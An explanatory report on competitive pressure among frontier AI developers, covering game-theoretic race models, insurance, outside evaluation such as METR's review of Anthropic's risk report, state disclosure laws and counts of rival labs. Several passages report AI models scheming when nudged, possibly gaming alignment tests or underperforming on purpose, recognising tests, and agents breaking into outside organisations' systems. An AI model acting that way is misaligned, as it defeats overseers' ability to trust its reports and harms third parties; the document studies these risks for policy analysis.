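The exclusions apply to businesses in general, most of which only use AI, so they are weak evidence about the insurance that frontier developers hold. They could make AI safer or less safe. A developer without insurance pays for its own mistakes, which ought to make it more careful as long as it can afford them. A business that uses AI without insurance may also press its supplier for a safer model. But victims get less if the company responsible runs out of money, and no insurer checks that company's precautions or prices its risk.

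### When disaster would end everyone's profits

Even without pressure from courts or insurers, a developer might hold back if a disaster would destroy its business. Fudenberg and Koh work out when that risk is enough to restrain it.

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, the fastest possible. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. As long as both firms stay at or below the threshold, there is no danger. If the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, λ, is the yearly rate at which this happens. It can rise as that firm gets further above the threshold, but the example below keeps it constant.

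Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, β. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows by α − β a year. Racing means advancing at full speed, while pacing means advancing at speed *g* to keep level with the threshold.

Suppose the firms discount future profits at 0.15 a year, joint growth α − β is 0.10, and *g* is 0.5. They start level with each other, on the threshold. If they pace, profits grow at half the full rate, 0.05, with no risk of disaster. Each firm is then worth

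1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10

times its current yearly profit. If they race, profits grow at 0.10, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, and each firm is worth

1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

The two values are equal when λ is 0.05. Above a yearly hazard of 5%, both firms are better off pacing together than racing together.

This comparison doesn't settle what the firms will do, because neither can choose for both. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.1 and the hazard is 6%. Each firm is then worth 9.1 if both race and 10 if both pace. But a firm that raced while its rival kept pacing would build an ever larger lead and be worth 16.7. Both will keep pacing only if each expects the other to notice a breach and start racing too, which would reduce the value of the firm that broke away to 9.1. When each firm can see the other's progress, that threat deters racing whenever a firm is worth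 more if both pace than if both race.

Even then, the firms may not pace. If they are level and one expects the other to race regardless, slowing down would not reduce the danger, because the other would still push the frontier above the threshold. The slower firm would only fall behind. Mutual racing is therefore stable too, although both firms would prefer mutual pacing.

It stops being stable when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 10% here. A leader at the threshold that paces briefly gives up capability at a rate of half a unit a year, which costs it profit at a rate of 10% a year, but it avoids the hazard during that time. When λ is above 10%, pacing is worthwhile even against a rival that never slows. The table shows how the outcomes change in this example.

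| Yearly hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | 18% | Only racing |
| 4% | 11.1 | 10 | 33% | Only racing |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | 55% | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | 70% | Only pacing |

Faster safety research reduces the growth that the firms give up by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the hazard at which pacing becomes possible falls from 5% to 2%.

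Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm can develop new capabilities for some time before it deploys them, and its rival finds out only then. At a hazard of 6%, pacing in this example breaks down if that delay is longer than about two years. The limit is about one year at 5.5% and about eight years at 8%, so delays of a few months would undo pacing only when the hazard is barely above 5%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a company, could shorten the delay.

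The firms may also start with models that are already above the threshold. Such a model stays dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. At a hazard of 8%, the two firms would wait together for a little over two years but would rather race than wait longer. If frontier models are already well beyond what safety research can handle, a general fear of disaster might not be enough to stop the race.

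All these thresholds are based only on the firms' own profits. At a hazard of 4% the firms race, knowing there is a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years, because the expected growth is worth it to them, though the public might well disagree. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. If each firm also had to pay damages of ten times its yearly profit at the time of a disaster, pacing together would become the better choice at a hazard of 2.5% instead of 5%.

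But a company that has just lost its profits would struggle to pay such damages. Insurance or money set aside in advance could cover them, as could heavy penalties for smaller incidents, imposed while the company can still pay. This is one reason California's lawsuit could matter more than one would expect from the harm to Hugging Face.

The model has only two firms, and it leaves out disasters that one of them survives. A real developer might expect a rival to take most of the blame, or a government to rescue the industry, and either belief would weaken its reason to slow down. The developer would also have to estimate the hazard, which nobody has measured. Two companies that put it at 2% and 8% would disagree about whether slowing down is worthwhile, even if both were completely selfish and rational.

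The frontier AI industry strongly meets the condition of external harm when third parties are the ones hurt, though the evidence comes mainly from one well-documented incident and two undecided lawsuits. The largest developers could pay for a great deal of damage, but no settled rule yet requires them to. The industry only partly meets the condition in a catastrophe that would also destroy the developers, because they have their own businesses to protect.

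## Can anyone outside a company tell how safe its models are?

A developer has little commercial reason to pay for safety that nobody outside the company can see. Suppose thorough testing adds 2 points to the cost of serving a customer, and customers would pay 3 points more for a model they knew to be well tested. The testing is then worth its cost. But if customers can't tell a tested model from an untested one, both sell at the same price, and the company that did the testing earns 2 points less on every sale. Customers can't rely on the company's own announcement that it was careful, because a careless company can make the same announcement at no cost.

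Rivals, like buyers, have trouble telling how safe a company's models are. When a company's choice to be careful depends on trusting its rival to do the same, two companies that would both prefer to be careful may rush because neither can prove its care to the other. A safety claim is more convincing if making it would hurt a careless company more than a careful one. A company can make such a claim by letting outsiders inspect it and publish what they find, since a company with something to hide has more to lose. The inspection is much less convincing if the company can block an unfavourable report.

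### What tests can and can't show

Some kinds of safety are easy to check. Anyone with access to a model can send it a thousand requests for help with building a weapon and count the refusals. A business can test a model on its own past cases and count the mistakes. Companies can therefore compete on refusals and reliability much as they compete on price.

Even these tests cover only what someone thinks to try. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

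Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a model gets through 10,000 tests without a dangerous act, a standard statistical bound still allows a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. The bound also assumes the tests resemble real use. A capable model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere.

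Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, evaluated six frontier models in 2024. Its *Scheming research* reports that several of them could scheme, meaning pursue a goal covertly, when researchers strongly nudged them towards one. The result doesn't show how often the models would scheme without the nudge. Developers do report scores on tests of whether their models have the intended aims. But Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests.

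Real incidents can be ambiguous too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that believed those instructions had no reason to treat its targets as real, so the incidents don't establish what it would do if it knew they were real.

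### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public attempt to check a developer's safety claims concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August. One part covers misalignment, when a model has aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

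Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. A third is that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain contexts. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its argument, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

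METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". For a similar review in 2025, METR had also used an internal critique by an Anthropic team, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

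Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. Limited capabilities are reassuring whatever a model's aims are, because a model can't cause a catastrophe that is beyond its abilities. A reviewer who relies on training has to know what the model's aims are, and one who relies on safeguards has to know that they would catch a model trying to evade them. Tests are poor evidence for either if the model may recognise that it is being tested. They are also imperfect evidence of ability, because a model might underperform on purpose.

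Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think, from examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

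METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's case, on the risk that models automate research and development, follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report. That report drew on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that the risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

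Anthropic's public wording was also more definite than its private wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Neither version is false, but only METR could see how close the estimate was to 2.

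### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR employees now work there with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

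OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | What the evaluators can see | Who decides on publication | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
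| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto it | Any part |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see | METR | Narrow categories of sensitive information |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | The assessors, though OpenAI can request delays | Confidential information |

A company's right to redact evidence can matter more than its lack of a veto over an outside reviewer's conclusions. Between August and October 2026, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic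 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. That requires a lot of trust, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

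Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and that evaluators would do more good by producing new evidence than by auditing those claims. Published evidence would also expose evaluators that were too friendly to companies, and help companies learn from one another, since talking privately to competitors is legally and socially awkward.

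Outside scrutiny has already led a developer to find a break-in it had missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by its models and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it came across a set its search had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

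Embedded evaluators don't yet cover the whole industry. An earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta used internally. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

### How independent are the evaluators?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Banks, by contrast, can't dismiss the supervisors who work inside them, though Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators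 to those supervisors.

The point about authority is hard to rebut while access remains voluntary. The point about independence is weaker in METR's case, since it has repeatedly and publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and took no payment for the autumn study apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Social ties could still affect which questions an evaluator asks, and a published report wouldn't show that.

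Accenture's funding is a more obvious problem, because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A developer could therefore choose a lenient evaluator and describe the arrangement in the same words it would use for a strict one.

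Evaluators need good methods as well as independence. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### What state laws require

The law now requires some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage serious risks. It also requires them to report safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE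 Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

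Buyers and rivals can read what a company has promised in its published framework, and an audit can show whether it keeps the promise. Neither shows how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Reporting deadlines also help little if the company doesn't know about the incident. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. Still, whistleblower protection lets employees correct a misleading public account, and a mandatory audit is harder to cancel than a voluntary one.

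### Openness about capability

Evidence that a rival is careful makes it less risky for a company to be careful too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that news about the rival's capability can ease or intensify a race, depending on how close the competitors are. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of their paper, modifies the 2013 model to show why.

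They keep its scoring, in which performance is capability minus the safety level *s*, but a lead only improves the odds of winning. A number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A common formula of this type gives a competitor that leads by *d* in performance a probability of winning of

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)).

A lead of 0.1 then gives a 60% chance of winning when *m* is 4 and 88% when *m* is 20.

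As a simple example, suppose enmity is 1 and only the winner's safety matters. A company then benefits only if it wins and its AI works, which has probability *ps*. Cutting safety raises *p* but lowers *s*, and the best balance is

*s* = 1/(*m*(1 − *p*)), up to a maximum of 1.

Two companies that know they are equally capable each have an even chance of winning, so both choose a safety level of 2/*m*, which is 0.5 when *m* is 4 and 0.1 when *m* is 20. A company that knows it is well ahead has a high *p* and can choose a higher safety level. The table gives the risk of disaster when both companies know the gap in capability between them. A gap of 1 equals the performance a company gives up by being completely safe.

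| Known gap in capability | Risk when *m* = 4 | Risk when *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 59% |
| 1 | 15% | 14% |

Emery and colleagues explain that openness about capability is often safer in less decisive races because competitors that aren't close can see that cutting corners would gain them little. Competitors that know only their own capability may still take the risk.

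The draft also has a version in which the loser can cause harm. Overall safety is γ times the winner's safety level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, where γ is between 0 and 1. For plausible values, the risk rises as the loser's share grows. Losers tend to be weaker competitors that took more risks, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's care. This version fits the AI industry better, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no company had won or lost a race. It also means outsiders need to check the safety of companies that are behind as well as the leader's.

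It is hard to be open about safety without revealing something about capability. METR accepted Anthropic's low risk rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which nobody can check without learning what the models can do. Anthropic described its redactions in the November study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason to withhold research methods, which a rival could copy, but a weaker reason to withhold the level of capability a company has reached, because hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh found. METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which revealed the pace to rivals but not how to match it. Whether such news calms them probably depends on how far behind they think they are.

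The industry largely meets the condition that outsiders can't check how safe a company's models are. Buyers and rivals can measure refusals and ordinary reliability, but METR's reviews suggest that even a well-informed outsider can't confirm that the most capable models would behave well when the stakes are high. The new access at Anthropic and OpenAI lets outsiders check more at those two companies, though both can still redact what evaluators publish. No American state will require an independent audit before 2028.

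## How many rivals are there, and does the number matter?

A frontier developer's rivals could be the companies level with it, the larger group a few months behind, or every company that would catch up if it slowed down. In late 2026 there were three companies at the front, about nine within six months of them, and about thirteen that might catch up.

### Counting the rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the three leading developers. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which brought Google closer to the lead than it had been since February. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in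 *The Epoch Brief*), which left Google eight points behind on this index. Epoch AI gives the same figure for the average gap in 2026 between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which people can use but not download.

Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, briefly joined the leaders. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that in October the model scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. By early December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though changes to the index may explain part of the drop.

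Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the distance as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a second Artificial Analysis index, which allows comparisons over time. This lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind that day, which left Amazon less than a week from falling outside a six-month limit.

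Four other companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Meta, are probably within about six months of the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models from Z.ai and DeepSeek were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, names Xiaomi and Meta among the companies whose models Moonshot overtook in October.

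How far open-weight models lag depends on the test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates public ones from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
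|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking tests by the UK institute (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

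Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks may be a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached each score earlier with models they hadn't released. If so, the real lags are longer than the measured ones.

### Who could catch up?

If the leaders slowed down, xAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax might catch up too, which brings the count to thirteen. A shortage of computing power could hold the Chinese companies back. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

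Chinese developers may also depend on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. If so, they would slow down when the leaders did. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, rejects this explanation of their progress, because Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor even after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, attributes the predecessor's strength to its own new designs. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences tightened.

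Several of the thirteen also depend on one another. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and run them in their own data centres. Both rent computing power to Anthropic and own part of the company, so two of Anthropic's competitors profit when it does well. OpenAI rents data centres from Microsoft and Oracle, among others, and relies heavily on Nvidia's chips. Meta and xAI have large data centres of their own but buy most of their chips from Nvidia. American export controls limit which chips the Chinese developers can buy, and some of them use Huawei's instead.

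### Why more firms can mean more risk

In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, firms shift resources from safety to speed as more competitors enter, even if the industry's total resources stay the same.

A simplified race shows why. Each firm puts a share *x* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If it wins, its AGI causes a disaster with probability *x*. An AGI that causes no disaster is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a disaster is worth −1 to every firm. So winning is worth (1 − *x*) − *x* = 1 − 2*x* on average.

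Suppose a firm moves slightly more of its resources into speed. It becomes more likely to win, but its AGI becomes more dangerous, which takes another 2*x* off the benefit. Winning also ends the race, so the firm gives up *U*, the payoff it expects if the race goes on. The firm stops adding speed when

1 − 2*x* − 2*x* = *U*, and therefore *x* = (1 − *U*)/4.

So a firm is more careful when it expects to do well in the race. Extra rivals worsen its prospects, because they reduce its chance of winning the prize but not its loss in a disaster. If *N* firms are equally matched and we ignore the time they have to wait, *U* is (1 − *x*)/*N* − *x*.

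When *x* is 25%, *U* is zero with three firms, so three is the critical market size in this example. With five firms and the same risk, each firm can expect 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10 from racing. A firm that dropped out could expect −0.25, because it would still face the risk of disaster but have no chance of the prize. Each firm therefore races even though it expects a loss.

The critical number of firms also determines whether extra resources make firms more or less careful. Extra resources bring AGI closer, and because firms discount the future, a nearer gain or loss counts for more. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, each expects a gain, so having it sooner raises *U* and makes firms more careful. If there are more, each expects a loss, so having it sooner lowers *U* and every firm hurries more to win before a rival's AGI can cause a disaster.

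The table shows both effects for firms that discount the future at 10% a year. Between them they would need a year on average to reach AGI if they put everything into speed.

| Number of firms | Expected payoff for each | Risk of disaster | Risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | −0.09 | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| 10 | −0.16 | 29.1% | 29.9% |

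The percentages depend on numbers chosen for simplicity, but the directions of the effects match the paper's results. The actual critical number depends on how firms see the stakes. In this kind of race, it equals the odds against disaster multiplied by the ratio of the prize to a firm's loss in a disaster. If the risk is 5% and the prize is as large as the loss, the critical number is 19, which is more than the number of companies counted above. If the loss is ten times the prize at the same risk, the critical number is 1.9, and even two firms would race at an expected loss.

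### Why two rivals may be the worst number

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models competitors who each decide how far to loosen the restrictions on their AI. A less restricted AI is a stronger product, but beyond some threshold, which nobody knows in advance, it causes a catastrophe and every competitor loses 1. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a prize worth π, and a number α sets how much the strength of their products matters in that competition.

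The competitors all end up equally loose. The loosest AI alone determines the danger, so a competitor with tighter restrictions makes nobody safer and only weakens its own product. In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to looseness, and the competitors settle on the safest level that none of them wants to abandon. The probability of catastrophe is then

1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)απ)].

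The table gives this probability when the prize is worth only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe.

| Competitors | Strength counts moderately (α = 3) | Strength is close to decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would take no risk, because it would get the prize anyway. Two are enough to create the danger, but the risk falls as more join. A slightly stronger product is less likely to beat nine competitors than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer however many others it hits. Polborn shows that this holds whenever the prize is worth no more than the loss.

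The result also depends on who the newcomers are. The competitor that most wants to win sets the level for everyone. Polborn keeps that competitor's eagerness fixed as others join, but a larger field is more likely to include someone unusually eager. If α is 3 and two competitors each have π = 0.1, the formula gives a risk of 6.7%. Adding a third with π = 0.5 raises the risk to 22%, while adding a third with π = 0.1 lowers it to 6.1%.

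Dropping all restrictions is always a stable outcome too, because one competitor's restrictions achieve nothing if the others have none. Polborn assumes that the competitors coordinate on the best stable outcome, which is probably harder for ten than for two.

### What makes the results differ

The two models differ mainly in what happens if a firm holds back. In Polborn's 2025 model, a firm that loosens the restrictions on its AI further than everyone else creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so it weighs the whole catastrophe against a small gain. In a race to be first, much of the danger exists anyway, because a rival will finish if the firm does not, and waiting becomes a worse option as the number of rivals grows.

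The 2026 model also keeps the industry's total resources fixed, but a real newcomer usually brings its own money and chips. Gan gives every lab its own computing power. If the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs, each lab puts 11% of its computing power into capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts.

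Gan also tries a version in which each new lab adds its own danger. In this version, each lab's research share can fall as the number of labs grows beyond three, partly because a head start gains a lab less when it has more rivals, as in Polborn's model. Total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, because more AI systems could go wrong.

Polborn's model gives every AI the same threshold, so if one is safe at a given level of restriction, they all are. Real AIs have different flaws. If five developers each ran an independent risk of 4.5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be just over 20%, compared with 13% for two developers at 6.7% each. This comparison is rough, because developers would choose different levels of care if their risks were independent, but it suggests that a larger field can be more dangerous even if each company is more careful.

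### How many would have to agree?

An agreement to slow down is also less likely to hold with more members. If each company has an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 73% for three companies, 39% for nine and 25% for thirteen.

One company's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule that binds every developer. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs face a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one cuts its research to the level that would be best for the labs jointly, the others slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57%. If all three cut to that level, the risk would be 6%.

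When one lab slows down, its rivals may speed up. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's summary of the 2026 model, competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution, but Gan finds that this depends on the number of labs. If *N* labs are moving at the same pace and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it. That multiple is zero for two labs, so the rival always slows. It is three for three labs and 63 for nine.

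The three leaders can start slowing down without the others, since nobody else is pushing the frontier forward, but their many close followers limit how long they would stay ahead. If the leaders stopped completely while the followers kept up their pace, Moonshot would draw level in about three months and Amazon in about six. If the leaders only halved their speed, they would have twice as long to bring the followers into the agreement. The followers might also slow down without stronger models to learn from. None of the five developers that signed a voluntary White House accord on safety in September is Chinese.

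Followers can also cause harm without catching up. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. No developer can enforce safeguards on weights that people have already downloaded. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the newer GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An agreement among the leaders would do little about dangers already present in models anyone can download, but it would do more about dangers that appear only in systems stronger than today's, because the leaders would normally build those first.

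### Would fewer companies be safer?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities.

After a merger among the American leaders, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi would still be competing with them. Even without those followers, going from three companies to two lowers the risk in Gan's model but slightly raises it in Polborn's.

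The harms of concentration are easier to predict. Customers would have less choice and would probably pay more. Interconnects already counts only four substantial providers of closed models. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that concentrated market power affects how well a government can guide private AI development. A government that relied on one company for its most capable AI would find it hard to fine that company, let alone shut it down. Outsiders would also have no competing model to compare with the monopolist's. The monopolist would no longer be racing rivals, but others would still bear much of the harm it caused.

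Adding the right competitor might work better than removing one. In the 2026 model, a public project that put safety ahead of speed could make AI development safer and encourage private companies to be more cautious. It would add a rival, but one much less eager to win than the others. The Harris School says Switzerland is moving towards something similar.

In Gan's model, the number of labs would stop mattering if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real developers publish late and keep much of their research private. Open publication would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the findings. A common rule would reduce risk by the same amount without that drawback and without any mergers, if the labs could agree on it and enforce it.

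Three companies compete at the very front, and often only one or two of them lead, which is too few to meet the condition that rivals are numerous. The wider group of about nine companies that could overtake the leaders within months of a pause is large enough to meet it. Several independent measures support this count, although their estimates of how far behind the followers are differ by months. The evidence that having more rivals makes companies less careful is much weaker, because it comes entirely from theoretical models with conflicting results.

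## Does the first to arrive take most of the reward?

A company has a reason to hurry only if arriving early is rewarded and hurrying makes an early arrival more likely. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, describes competitive pressure as the slope of a curve that plots a company's chance of winning against the effort it puts into winning, with its rivals' effort held fixed. The curve is flat in a lottery, where effort makes no difference, and for a company so far ahead or behind that extra effort can't alter the result. It is steepest when rivals are level.

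Gan uses the same kind of curve as Emery and colleagues to relate a lead to the chance of winning, but measures the lead in months. A number κ, which replaces *m*, sets how much a lead counts. The table compares a contest at Gan's value of κ, 0.075, with a much more decisive one.

| Lead already held | Chance of winning, κ = 0.075 | Gain from one more month | Chance of winning, κ = 0.5 | Gain from one more month |
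|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.9 points | 50% | 12.2 points |
| 6 months | 61% | 1.8 points | 95% | 1.8 points |
| 12 months | 71% | 1.5 points | 99.8% | 0.1 points |

The incentive to hurry is this gain multiplied by the prize. With a prize of $500 billion, gaining a month is worth about $9 billion to either of two evenly matched companies in the mild contest and $61 billion in the decisive one. If skipping a month of testing added $20 billion to a company's expected losses from accidents, the company would skip it only in the decisive contest.

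In Dafoe's account, as pressure rises, companies that can't keep up drop out, and the rest spend more on winning and less on everything else, including safety work that doesn't improve the product. This can happen even if a company endangers only itself, because each company improves its odds by worsening the others', so together they put too much into the contest. Critics blame harm to outsiders instead, and argue that competition would produce enough safety if a company's failures hurt only itself and its customers.

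### Revenue and market share

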